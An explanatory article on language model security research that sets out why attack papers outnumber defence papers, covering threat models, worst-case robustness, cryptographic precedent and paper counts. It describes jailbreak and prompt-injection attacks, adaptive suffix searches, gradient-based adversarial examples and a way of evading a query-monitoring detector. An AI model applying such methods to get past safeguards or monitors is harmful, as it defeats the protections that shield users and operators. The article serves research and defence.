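# Attack and defence in language model security research: why attacks dominate and why defences are judged by them

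## Attacks, defences and what each can prove

Language model security is the branch of computer security that studies how people misuse or hijack large language models and how developers can stop them. A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. It can answer questions and write code, and if a developer connects it to other software, it can also send e-mail or operate a computer. As safeguards, companies that offer these models train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making a weapon, and many also run separate filters on the models' inputs and outputs.

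An attack is a method of making a model or system do what its makers tried to prevent. A defence is a method meant to prevent, detect or limit attacks. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who gives the model an input that makes it produce what its safeguards should block. Some people write jailbreaks by hand, and some have another language model write them. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a third method, a search procedure that computes a string of text to add to the request. In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who plants instructions in a web page, e-mail or document for somebody else's model to read, and the victim is often that model's user.

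Researchers in this field publish more attacks than defences, and they usually present defences as answers to known attacks. This is largely because of what an attack and a defence can each prove.

Neither an attack nor a defence can prove much without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat the threat model as part of the defence. Without one, they argue, either no experiment could contradict the defender's claim or almost any experiment could. The claim "our chatbot resists jailbreaks" has this problem. It becomes testable if the defender specifies which kinds of requests the chatbot refuses, and that the user can type up to a thousand words and sees only the replies. An attack that exceeds the stated limits may reveal something useful about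 the system, but it does not break the defence, because the defender never claimed to stop it.

The attacker's knowledge matters most for testing. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model's internals, and in a black-box attack, only to its inputs and outputs. A defence that withstands every white-box attacker also withstands every black-box attacker with the same goals and limits, because the black-box attacker has less access. The reverse does not hold, so researchers who want a demanding test prefer the white-box setting even when no real attacker would have that access.

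The easiest way to test a defence is to run it against a fixed test set, a list of attack inputs collected beforehand, and report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that work. Often a judge model, a second language model, decides which attempts worked. But the people who made the inputs in a fixed test set tuned them against older defences. A filter that catches gibberish will score very well against a list of gibberish strings, yet that result doesn't predict how well it will stop an attacker who knows about the filter and writes fluent sentences. An adaptive attack is one designed or tuned against the particular defence under test, and Carlini and colleagues hold that an evaluation without one is "of very limited utility". A fixed test set can support only an attack-specific claim, that the defence protects against the attacks on the list.

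### One input against every input

Worst-case robustness is how a system behaves on the most damaging input that the threat model allows. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, give a formula for it, which in slightly simplified notation reads:

$$d^*(x) = \max_{x' \in C(x)} d\big(f(x), f(x')\big)$$

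Here x is an ordinary input, for instance a plainly worded harmful request that the model refuses. C(x) is the set of inputs the attacker may send in its place, for instance the same request with up to twenty extra tokens (words or pieces of words) at the end, and x' is any member of that set. The model together with its defences is f, and d measures how far the output f(x') has moved from the output f(x) in a harmful direction. The maximum is over all of C(x), so d\*(x) is the largest harmful change in output that any allowed input can cause, which defenders want to keep small.

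Nobody can compute d\*(x) directly for a system of realistic size. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^100 strings of twenty tokens, and Schwinn and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard in most practical settings, so no known method solves it efficiently in general. Researchers therefore look for lower and upper bounds. An attacker who finds one x' that causes a harmful change has shown that d\*(x) is at least that large, so an attack gives a lower bound on the damage. A certificate gives an upper bound, because it is a mathematical proof that no input in C(x) can cause more than a certain change. Researchers often obtain one by randomising the input and reasoning about the average output. A certified defence is one that comes with such a proof. Some researchers, including Chen and colleagues, measure robustness instead of damage, in which case attacks give the upper bound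 and certificates the lower bound.

An attack is much easier to prove than a defence. An attack paper needs only one example, which a reader with access to the same system can check. A defence paper makes a claim about every member of C(x), and any list of failed attacks covers only a tiny fraction of them. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack succeeds.

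Random testing does not help much. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails on one input in a billion. A tester who tries a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing it fail, and will probably report that it never does. But an attacker searches for the failure instead of sampling at random, and a rare failure, once found, does the same damage as a common one.

Experiments by Chen and colleagues show that a successful attack proves more about a defence than a failed one does. They ran a strong adaptive white-box attack on three open models, using fifty harmful requests. Against four defences that treat the same input the same way every time, the share of requests that the models still refused fell to 0% in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and defence, and to 2% in the twelfth. These results show that the four defences fail against a white-box attacker,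 though Chen and colleagues add that such defences may still help against attackers who know less. Against three defences that randomly alter the input before the model reads it, the models still refused between 62% and 88% of the requests. Chen and colleagues do not consider this a success for the defences, because the attacker could add twenty tokens, which is enough to change what a request appears to mean. They think the randomness probably hampered the search, so that the attack missed inputs within the twenty-token limit that would have worked.

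A certificate closes that gap, within limits. Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, stress that a proof gives certainty about a mathematical model, and that only observation can show how well the model fits the world. *SoK*, Böhme's (2024) review of guarantees in software security, collects cases in which the fit was poor. Researchers proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, let information flow only where its security policy allowed. Five years later, other researchers discovered Spectre, a leak in the underlying processor that broke this property. Every step of the proof was correct, but its model did not include that kind of processor. For language models, the corresponding weak point is C(x), because a certificate that covers a few changed tokens gives no guarantee when the attacker rewrites the whole request.

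Language models add a difficulty for attackers as well as defenders. For an image classifier, d is easy to define because a label is either right or wrong. Schwinn and colleagues point out that with text, human raters disagree about what is harmful, and a reply can fall between a refusal and real help, for instance by agreeing to a request and then giving useless instructions. They add that no standard measure of distance between two texts captures their meaning. So even the single example on which an attack paper rests can be disputed.

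### Why nobody can observe security

The imbalance is older than language models, and *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) works out its consequences for security advice in general. A thief who guesses the password to a bank account shows that the password was insecure, but a password that nobody has guessed isn't thereby shown to be secure, because a thief may still guess it tomorrow. Unless someone names a deadline, people can observe that something is insecure but never that it is secure.

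Herley's main point is that no observation can refute a claim that a security measure is necessary. Much security advice has the form "you must do X to be secure", which means that everything safe has property X. To refute it, a critic would have to produce something that is safe and lacks X, but nobody can ever observe that something is safe. A claim that X is sufficient, however, can be refuted by a single break of a system that has X.

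A new attack can show that the existing measures were too few, but no event can show that they were too many, so measures accumulate. Since each rests on an assumption that nobody can test, there is no systematic way to decide which matter most or which to drop when the budget runs out.

Herley tries several definitions of security that might avoid this problem. One counts a system as secure when it meets a written list of goals. Anyone can check whether it does, but an attacker who uses a method the list overlooked will still cause harm. The defenders will then add a goal, and still no observation will show that an older goal was unnecessary. Another definition says that a system is secure if a bad outcome *cannot* happen. Any proof of this has to start from assumptions about the attacker. If the proof wrongly assumes that attackers can't do something, a successful attack will expose the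 mistake, but no observation will ever expose a wrong assumption that they *can* do something.

A more modest claim is that X improves security. If people who do X suffer fewer thefts than people who don't, the claim is supported. If there is no difference, its supporters still have good replies. X may help only in an emergency, as lifeboats help only when a ship sinks. Attackers may have found an easier route for now, or the attack may be so rare that only a study of millions of people would detect the effect. Herley accepts all of these replies and concludes that the claim becomes testable only when its supporters state in advance the conditions under which a difference should appear.

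Passwords are Herley's main example. Experts tell users to make them long, unique to each account and free of dictionary words, to change them regularly and never to write them down. Herley found no organisation that backed these rules with evidence of better outcomes. He also mentions that he used a six-letter lowercase password at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident. Following all the rules at once can be impossible. Somebody with a hundred accounts and a different random 40-bit password for each would have to memorise 4,525 random bits, as much as the first 1,362 places of pi.

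In a 2016 blog post, *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier called the argument "both true and not true". He wrote that comparing what different measures cost and achieve is hard, and often more an art than a science, but possible. Herley agreed in the comments and asked for more such comparisons, but objected to people who respond to a lack of observed benefit by saying "given a sufficiently motivated attacker".

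A paper on defending language models normally claims that its defence is sufficient within a threat model. A successful attack can disprove that claim, and attack papers regularly do so. Attacks can't disprove a claim that a defence is necessary. If a company puts an input filter and an output filter around a model trained to refuse, a break shows that these defences were not enough, but a year without breaks doesn't show whether one of the filters was superfluous. Developers are still better placed to find out than people who write password rules, because they can switch off one filter, repeat the same attacks and compare the success rates. This is the kind of conditional test Herley asks for, and its result holds for the attacks they ran.

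### Cryptography and the duty to break things

Cryptographers faced the same problem long before language models existed, and they responded by making attack the test of a design. In 1883, August Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers. Under the second, a cipher system must not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern reading, that security must lie in the choice of key alone and everything else counts as public knowledge. Claude Shannon's phrase "the enemy knows the system" expresses the same assumption.

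Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning, and the preference for white-box and adaptive tests follows from it. If attackers will eventually learn how a defence works, testing it against an attacker who doesn't know measures the wrong thing. The defender may keep secret something that works like a key, such as random numbers drawn afresh for every input, as long as it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. The defence algorithm doesn't meet these conditions.

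A designer's failure to find a flaw in a system does not show that the system is secure. In a passage the field still quotes, Schneier (1998) argued in the security newsletter *Crypto-Gram* that anyone, from the most clueless amateur to the best cryptographer, can create a cipher that he himself cannot break. It is hard to create one that nobody else can break after years of trying, and the only way to show that a cipher is that strong is to let the best cryptographers try for years. In *Schneier's Law*, Schneier traces the idea back to Charles Babbage, who remarked in 1864 that everyone slightly acquainted with deciphering is convinced he can construct a cipher that nobody else can decipher.

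Schneier's newsletter concluded from this that a newcomer who wants to design ciphers should begin by breaking other people's. Conferences mostly rejected designs from unknown authors but accepted their papers breaking existing ciphers, and nobody would listen to a designer who had broken none. Schneier applied the same standard to Twofish, which he co-designed. He wrote that anyone could have designed something like it, and that its strength lay in the more than 1,000 hours the team had spent attacking it and weakened versions of it. Attack papers in cryptography thus removed bad ciphers and also served as a professional qualification, which helps explain why a field that thinks this way produces so many attacks.

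Twofish was an entry in the contest that gave this norm its best-known success. DES, the US government's cipher from the 1970s, had keys so short that in 1998 a purpose-built machine found one in 56 hours by trying possible keys. In 1993 officials had offered a successor, SKIPJACK, whose design was classified. They let five chosen experts examine it, but the experts' favourable report changed few minds. Smid (2021), who was responsible for the next attempt at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recounts in *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* how the institute chose a public process instead. In 1997 it announced an open competition, asked for complete public specifications with an analysis of known attacks, and invited the world's cryptographers to break the entries. It had no money for outside research and could offer only honour and material for publications.

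NIST received 21 submissions, of which 15 were complete. By the second conference, in March 1999, researchers had claimed attacks on five of the 15, and none of those five reached the final. Competing teams had good reason to attack one another's ciphers, and the Twofish team announced attacks on two rival entries. Participants also devised a way to grade ciphers that nobody had broken. A cipher scrambles its input in repeated rounds, so they compared the number of rounds in the full design with the largest number that anyone could break, and called the difference the security margin. After further public analysis of the five finalists, NIST chose the Belgian entry, Rijndael, as the AES cipher (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)*, 2001).

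The contest shows that "break it to prove it" can produce something people trust, but it depended on conditions that language model research mostly lacks. The entries were short, exact specifications that stayed fixed during each round, and the participants agreed on what counted as a break. They could also use a security margin to tell whether a cipher had survived narrowly or comfortably. Companies, by contrast, often revise language models and their filters and seldom publish the details, and people may not agree that a break has occurred, as the trouble with defining d shows. Years of failed attacks on AES accumulate as evidence because the cipher has stayed the same, whereas failed attacks on last year's chatbot are rather weak evidence about this year's.

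### Penetrate and patch

Attacking systems to find their faults had a worse reputation elsewhere in computer security. In the 1960s computers began to serve many users at once, and the US military wanted to keep secret and unclassified work on the same machine. It sent in "tiger teams", officially approved groups who attacked a system on behalf of its makers or the public to find its faults. AI companies now call this red teaming. A panel that reported to the Air Force in 1972 noted that tiger teams had succeeded whenever they tried to get round a system's controls. The panel thought that trying to patch the holes was difficult, expensive and probably futile (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997, *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*).

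In *Computer Security*, Schell (1979) describes working on a team that broke into computer systems. After the team broke into GCOS, a Pentagon system, another organisation spent a great deal of effort fixing basically the same system. The team got round the fixes and this time also reached classified files on other computers in the network. The team also broke into Multics, a later system with the best security design it had encountered. The manufacturer then corrected every implementation flaw the team had reported, but the corrections introduced a new flaw, which the team used to break in again.

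Critics came to call this "penetrate and patch". Each round removes the holes that one team happened to find in the time it had, and leaves the number of remaining holes unknown. Schell concluded that "the absence of demonstrated compromise is absolutely not a demonstration of security", a point Herley later put in general terms. The attacks were still useful, because they persuaded the 1972 panel that the whole approach had to change. The panel proposed an $8 million programme to gather the security functions into a small "security kernel" that people could check thoroughly. The critics objected to stopping at the patch, and their objection applies with some force to a language model developer who collects the latest jailbreaks, trains the model to refuse them and reports a better score on the same list.

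### What the attacker has to pay

People in security often summarise this by saying that attackers need only one vulnerability, while defenders have to be perfect. Alex Gaynor criticised the saying in a 2018 essay, *The worst truism in information security*, because it implies that a system is either secure or insecure. Every large system has some vulnerability, so by that standard nothing is secure and defence is hopeless. Gaynor argues that skilled practitioners think more like economists. They ask what it costs to break into a system, what skills that takes and what the attacker stands to gain, and they consider a defence successful when breaking in costs more than it is worth to the attacker.

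Much useful work makes sense only in those terms. Without removing any flaws, a defender can wall off parts of a system, so that an attacker needs several vulnerabilities in a row, or store data in a form that is worth little to a thief. Monitoring reverses the saying, because an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed must avoid every mistake, while the defender needs to catch only one. Gaynor warns that a defender who has planned for bored teenagers but faces a military intelligence service will badly misjudge the costs.

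The saying holds as a statement about proof. A single counterexample disproves the claim that no allowed input causes harm, however much effort it took to find. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study that broke a series of image classifier defences, argues that slowing an attack from one second to ten does not make a defence more robust. Likewise, d\*(x) in the formula above has no term for effort. But the saying fails as a forecast of who will win, because real attackers must spend time and resources on their search and can be caught while searching.

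How well a language model can be protected depends on how people access it. A company that runs the model on its own servers can watch for repeated attempts and close accounts. An attacker who can download the model can search for attacks in private, limited only by time and computing power. Finding an attack can also take much more work than using it. One person may work for weeks on a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unblocks a whole class of forbidden requests, and everyone who reads about it afterwards can use it without repeating that work.

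A defender can still reasonably claim to have made attacks difficult, though not impossible, and some researchers now measure safeguards by how much effort an attack takes. This claim needs evidence. Gaynor notes that developers tend to overestimate how hard it is to get past their own protections, and says they should have red teams measure the difficulty instead of guessing.

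## Counting attack and defence papers

Because it is easier to prove that an attack works than that a defence does, one would expect researchers to publish more attacks. Several groups have counted the papers, and attack papers outnumber defence papers in most of their counts, but the margin depends heavily on which papers they include.

### Zhang's count

The broadest count comes from Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, a position paper from May. Zhang took 16 "systematisation of knowledge" reviews, each of which organises the existing research on one topic in AI security. The topics range from speech recognition to language models. Zhang labelled the papers in the reviews' bibliographies by hand, using each paper's title and the review's description of it, and checking the abstract in doubtful cases. A paper counted as an attack if its main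 contribution was to find, demonstrate, improve or evaluate a way of exploiting a weakness, and as a defence if it was to prevent, detect, limit or certify against such exploitation. Zhang left out surveys, benchmarks and papers in which neither attack nor defence dominated.

After removing duplicates, Zhang had 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, or 1.24 attack papers for every defence paper. For a second sample, Zhang read more surveys and counted the attack and defence papers on each survey's topic. Fifteen of these surveys gave a ratio, and the mean was 2.15 attack papers for every defence paper.

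That mean overstates attacks' lead because it averages ratios. For example, a survey with 40 attacks and 10 defences and another with 10 attacks and 40 defences have 50 of each in total, but the mean of their ratios, 4 and 0.25, is above 2. Adding up the papers in the 15 surveys instead gives 627 attacks and 374 defences, or 1.68 to 1. Zhang's table also lists a survey of machine unlearning (methods of making a trained model forget particular data) with 14 attacks and 68 defences, which the mean omits. Including it lowers the ratio to 1.45 to 1.

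The total from the 16 reviews also depends on which reviews are included. A review of black-box attacks by Suya and colleagues cites 172 attacks and 5 defences, while a review of certified defences by Li and colleagues cites 19 attacks and 162 defences. Readers can use Zhang's table to recalculate the ratio without these two reviews, but only from raw counts, which include a paper once for each review that cites it.

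| Reviews included | Attack papers | Defence papers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16, without duplicates | 644 | 518 | 1.24 |
| All 16, raw counts | 787 | 563 | 1.40 |
| Without black-box attacks | 615 | 558 | 1.10 |
| Without certified defences | 768 | 401 | 1.92 |
| Without either | 596 | 396 | 1.51 |

Attacks outnumber defences in every row, but the lead varies between 10% and 92%, so its existence is more certain than its size. Zhang's text gives 11 of 16 as the number of reviews that cite more attacks than defences, but the table shows 12. The median ratio of attacks to defences is about 1.8, both in the 16 reviews and in the further surveys. This is probably the best short summary of the data, since no single review can move a median very far.

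Even the median depends on which topics happened to have a review. Zhang notes that the reviews with more defences mostly deal with one defensive method, and so are poor evidence about the field as a whole. But Zhang also notes that the five reviews with the largest lead for attacks each deal with one class of attack, so they should be discounted for the same reason. The counts also depend on how papers are labelled. One of those five reviews covers tools that people use to stop facial recognition systems from identifying them. Zhang classed these tools as attacks because they defeat a recognition system, although their users would call them protection. If all 48 attack papers in that review were counted as defences, the raw ratio would fall from 1.40 to 1.21.

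### Language models

Four of the further surveys deal with language models. Yi and colleagues (2024) cite 53 attack papers and 30 defence papers, Dong and colleagues (2025) cite 37 and 17, Knowlton and colleagues (2026) cite 25 and 31, and Hakim and colleagues (2026) cite 41 and 8. The totals are 156 attack papers and 86 defence papers, or 1.81 to 1, though they probably count some papers more than once.

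The two surveys from 2026 both cover jailbreaks and the defences against them, yet one lists more defences than attacks and the other lists five times as many attacks as defences. The balance in a bibliography evidently depends a lot on what its compilers chose to cite. Zhang acknowledges that the data show how reviewers represent the field, and that measuring its output directly would need a much larger and independent collection of papers.

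Two of the 16 main reviews also concern language models. Meeus and colleagues reviewed membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a particular text was in a model's training data, and cited 43 attacks and 8 defences. Wang and colleagues reviewed guardrails, the filters and checks that developers put around a model to stop jailbreaks, and cited 35 attacks and 58 defences. Adding both reviews to the four surveys gives 234 attacks and 152 defences, or 1.54 attacks per defence.

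### Where and when the gap appears

Attack papers outnumber defence papers by a much wider margin at security conferences than at AI conferences. In Zhang's main sample, security venues published 189 attack papers and 90 defence papers, or 2.10 to 1, while AI venues published 332 and 297, or 1.12 to 1. All four leading security conferences published more attack papers than defence papers, with ratios from 1.95 to 1 at ACM CCS to 3.50 to 1 at USENIX Security. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the main machine learning conferences, each published slightly more defence papers than attack papers. Computer vision conferences are the exception among AI venues, with ratios from 4.64 to 1 at CVPR to 17 to 1 at ECCV, though the ECCV figure is probably based on one or two defence papers.

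Zhang concludes that each research community's norms influence what it publishes. That may well be right, but the choice of reviews could also explain part of the pattern. The review of certified defences contributes 162 defences, a large share of all those in the sample, and such mathematical work tends to appear at machine learning conferences. This one review may account for much of the near-balance between attacks and defences there.

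Attack and defence papers were similarly few until about 2015. A gap opened around 2016, widened between 2017 and 2022 and was largest in 2021. After 2022 both counts fall and the gap narrows. Zhang attributes this to delay, since a review takes years to write and publish and misses recent work. The yearly data therefore end at roughly the time language model security began to grow rapidly.

### Other counts

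Counting every relevant paper at a fixed set of conferences avoids the dependence on reviews. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critique of research on evasion attacks, did this for IEEE S&P and USENIX Security. Evasion attacks alter an input so that a trained model gives a wrong output. In 2023 the two conferences accepted 21 attack papers on evasion and 4 defence papers. That ratio, above 5 to 1, is higher than Zhang's for the same conferences, but it covers only one year and one kind of attack.

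*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collected research up to 15 August 2026 on robots and other physical machines that run on large AI models, and found 58 attacks and 61 defences. The totals are close because they include work that doesn't directly concern such machines. Of the records that do, 50 are attacks and 36 are defences. Most of the remaining defences come from neighbouring subjects such as autonomous driving. Some of the defences detect or correct a robot's failures whether or not an attacker caused them.

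Other sources measure how much researchers publish, but not the balance between attacks and defences. Nicholas Carlini, who has broken many published defences, kept a list of papers on adversarial examples, the altered inputs used in evasion attacks. According to Waseda University's *New pages*, the list stopped in September 2025 with 13,697 entries. A group at Waseda has continued it with a classifier trained on Carlini's entries, which scores each new preprint and keeps those that reach 40%. By 1 September 2026 the classifier had added 2,806 papers, about eight a day. The 226 papers from August include attacks on robots, certified defences, surveys, benchmarks and a theorem about how many examples a learning method needs, so the total does not give a ratio of attacks to defences.

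In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) examined 932 papers on language models published between January 2023 and the first half of 2026. The papers came from a database designed to collect attacks and vulnerabilities, so it cannot show how many defences exist. The researchers used a language model to extract 6,366 mentions of attacks and merged these into 2,521 distinct attacks. Much of the apparent variety came from different names for the same attack. GCG, which searches for a string of text to add to a request, appeared under 29 names. Since 2024, only about 18% of newly reported attacks have added something to the researchers' classification, so the number of attack papers considerably overstates the number of new ideas.

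Research on the weaknesses of language models has also grown faster than language model research as a whole. *LLLMs* (2025), a survey of this work, found that it made up over 30% of language model papers by 2025, and that preprints had shifted towards security risks, among other topics. The NDSS Symposium, one of the four leading security conferences, reported that AI and machine learning security had become its largest submission topic for 2025.

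### Why attack papers outnumber defence papers

Zhang offers six explanations: novelty, evaluation, publication, an arms race, cost and industrial secrecy. The counts can test very little of this.

Zhang suggests that a paper exposing an unexpected weakness in a trusted system is easier to present and review than one reporting a modest gain in protection, which a later attack may overturn. The strong lead of attack papers at all four security conferences fits this explanation, but the figures cover only published papers. If researchers submit three attack papers for every defence paper, a conference with no preference will publish them in the same proportion. Telling these explanations apart would require acceptance rates for each kind of paper, which Zhang's data do not include.

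Researchers can often claim novelty for an attack that applies a known technique to a new target, and every new model is a new target. Security reviewers value novelty. *Flawed, but like democracy we don't have a better system* reports interviews with 21 reviewers for top security conferences in 2019 and 2020 about how they judged papers. Nineteen mentioned novelty, nine correctness and three practicality. This makes Zhang's explanation plausible but doesn't confirm it, because defences can be novel too and the interviewers did not ask reviewers to compare attack and defence papers. Iyer and colleagues' finding that most reported attacks are variations on known ones also fits, but they did not measure what share of defences are variations.

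The explanation based on evaluation is that reviewers demand less of attacks than of defences, much as an attacker needs only one input that works while a defence must handle every input. An attack succeeds if it breaks one version of one model under favourable conditions, while reviewers expect a defence to hold across models, datasets and adaptive attackers without making the system slower or less useful. Zhang's example is gradient inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs private training data from the updates that participants in a joint training project send to one another. The attack tends to work best when an update comes from a single training example, but a defence has to work in broader, more realistic settings.

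Two defence papers that ICLR rejected in 2020, both described in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, support this explanation. Reviewers of one suspected that the method only made attacks harder to design and gave no real robustness. A reviewer of the other asked for adaptive attacks, which its authors had already run. They asked how to design a stronger one and got no answer. At least one case does not support the explanation. Carlini (2024) reported in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* that the conference had accepted a defence with a bug in its evaluation code, and that changing one line reduced the model's accuracy to 0%. The standard for defences may be strict but unevenly applied. None of these cases shows how often reviewers err in either direction.

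Reviewers' expectations may also explain why researchers present defences as answers to known attacks. Simha Sethumadhavan, who has served on nearly twenty programme committees, caricatured a harsh reviewer on the blog Computer Architecture Today. This reviewer believes that a defence must respond to a known or popular attack, must stop the strongest attackers and is worthless if it has any weakness. Sethumadhavan says that no real reviewer holds all these views, though some occasionally show traces of them. Sethumadhavan also grants that a defence against an attack nobody has demonstrated may turn out more expensive than necessary. But if conferences reject all such papers, defenders can only react to attacks, which is a particular problem for hardware, where a prototype takes years.

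There is even less evidence for the remaining three explanations. In the arms-race account, researchers see each defence as a temporary repair, while the discovery of a weakness keeps its prestige even after the exploit stops working. The gap has lasted since 2016, which is consistent with this account but also with every other explanation on the list.

It is a little easier to check whether cost explains the imbalance. Horváth and colleagues reviewed attacks that copy a neural network by measuring physical signals from the hardware it runs on. A laboratory can mount them with fairly accessible equipment, while a defence may require a new chip design, and the review cites 70 attacks and 16 defences. Du and colleagues, who reviewed gradient leakage, found that comparatively simple software changes can sometimes help if developers tune them carefully. They still cite 40 attacks and 14 defences,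 so the cost of defences can hardly be the whole reason.

No count of publications can include defences that companies keep secret. Companies have good reason to protect their models but little reason to publish how they do it. Nayan and colleagues, who reviewed the theft of models from phones and other devices, wrote that for several kinds of theft they were "not aware of industry defense solutions". If companies do have such defences, the shortage is smaller than a count of papers indicates, whereas under the other five explanations the shortage is real.

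### Whether the imbalance is a fault

Zhang criticises the field for rewarding people more for finding weaknesses than for repairing them, even where the weaknesses are already well known. Zhang does not ask for fewer attack papers or for equal numbers of attack and defence papers. Zhang considers two objections at length.

One objection is that researchers must map the threats before they can defend against them, and that until they do, more defence papers would mean more weak or misleading defences. There is a precedent in research on image classifiers, where Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) complained in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* of a "flurry" of defence papers, most of which dealt with abstract games unrelated to any specific security concern. Attack research can also show that a threat is smaller than people thought, as Du and colleagues did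 for gradient leakage.

Zhang replies that researchers have spent years on adversarial examples, membership inference and model theft, so another attack in those areas is worth less than a better defence. Carlini (2021) made a similar point in a set of slides, telling colleagues that they were now "really good at generating adversarial examples" and should turn to real systems with realistic threat models. Zhang also argues that if attacks led only because the field was at an early stage, their lead should have shrunk as the field matured, but it grew. This second argument is weaker because new kinds of system kept appearing during those years, each with its own threats to map, so the field as a whole may never have left the early stage.

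The robot data fit the mapping argument poorly, because that argument implies that a young subject should begin with attacks. Liu and colleagues found 38 defences and 27 attacks from 2023 to 2025. Attacks moved ahead only in 2026, with 30 against 23 defences by mid-August. This evidence is limited because many of those defences come from neighbouring subjects.

Attack papers also do not necessarily cover the areas that most need study. Iyer and colleagues classified 507 types of attack, of which 377 aim to get past a model's safety training. None of the six public benchmarks they examined tests attacks that disrupt a service, for example by making a model produce enormous amounts of text at the operator's expense. Liu and colleagues found only two attacks and two defences that involve a robot's context and long-term memory, compared with 29 attacks on its perception. They suggest that perception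 attracts papers partly because experiments on it are relatively easy to measure, and they warn that a count of papers reflects academic attention and cannot show where the danger is greatest.

The other objection is that the field has enough ideas for defences and too few defences in use. A published method may slow a system down, make it less accurate or require new hardware, and another paper will not solve those problems. Zhang accepts much of this and widens the proposal to include engineering, maintenance, benchmarks and better ways for companies to share what they learn. But a defence kept inside one company adds nothing to public knowledge of what works, so Zhang still wants stronger incentives for open research.

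*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* argues that researchers have concentrated on making the model itself robust, although real systems rely on several layers of protection. In one simulation, an attacker repeatedly queried an image classifier while a detector called Blacklight looked for suspicious queries. Blacklight caught a white-box attacker in 93 of 100 runs, and in 75 of 100 when the attacker put 35 rounds of ordinary images between attack rounds. In a separate test on 117,577 photographs of landmarks, it raised no false alarms. An attacker could avoid detection by using harmless queries to train a copy of the classifier and then searching for attacks on the copy. Blacklight would therefore fail if it were required to protect against every input, but it would still slow down an attacker who has to query the real system.

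The same critique argues for publishing imperfect defences, provided they come with realistic threat models. Its example is AI-Guardian, a defence that turned out to have flaws after publication. AI-Guardian's developers then improved it together with the people who had attacked it.

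## Image classifier defences, 2016 to 2020

Most of the present standards for testing a defence, including white-box access and adaptive attacks, come from research on image classifiers. An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "cat" or "truck". Between 2016 and 2020, researchers published dozens of ways to protect classifiers against manipulated pictures, and a small circle of colleagues broke nearly all the ones they examined. The breaks kept exposing new mistakes in how people tested defences, and researchers developed the standards in response to those mistakes.

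### Adversarial examples

In 2013, Biggio and colleagues and Szegedy and colleagues showed that an attacker could make a neural network misclassify a picture with changes too small for a person to notice. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. Some researchers use the term for any input that an attacker designs to make a model err, but most defence papers of the period dealt only with small changes to pictures that the model had classified correctly.

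A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers, here scaled from 0 for dark to 1 for bright. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes three common ways to measure how much two pictures differ. L0 is the number of pixels that changed, L2 is the straight-line distance between the two lists of numbers, and L∞ is the largest change to any single number. Many papers set an L∞ limit of about 0.031, so the attacker can change every pixel, but none by more than about 3% of the range from dark to bright.

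To find a harmful change within such a limit, attackers usually follow the gradient, which gives, for each input number, how fast the model's score changes when that number rises slightly. A very simple classifier shows why this works. Suppose it has 10,000 inputs, multiplies each by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, and adds up the results. A positive total means "cat" and a negative one "dog". A certain picture has a score of 2, and the attacker may move each input by up to 0.03. The attacker lowers every input that has a positive weight and raises every input that has a negative one. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0003, but together they lower it by

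$$10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.03 = 3,$$

so the score falls to −1 and the cat becomes a dog. If the attacker instead chose the direction of each change at random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the score would typically move by about 0.03. This is why a classifier can cope well with random noise and still fail against an attacker.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave much like linear classifiers. They used this idea to derive the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the full allowed amount in whichever direction increases the model's error. One network misclassified 89.4% of the resulting pictures, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The explanation is doubtful, because *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks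 behave less linearly in the direction of this attack than in random directions. Later attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. The best known is projected gradient descent (PGD), which brings the picture back within the limit whenever a step exceeds it.

### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed one of the first defences that seemed to work well. Distillation means training one network to imitate the outputs of another. The method relies on the last step of a classifier, the softmax function, which turns the raw scores z for the categories into probabilities p:

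$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

T is the temperature, normally 1, and a higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly. The defender trains a first network at a high temperature, such as 100, and records the probabilities it gives for every training picture. For a handwritten seven, these might be 80% "seven" and 20% "one". The defender then trains a second network of the same size to reproduce those probabilities at the same temperature, and runs it at temperature 1 after training. The richer labels were meant to keep the network from fitting its training pictures too closely, and so remove the blind spots where adversarial examples were thought to lie.

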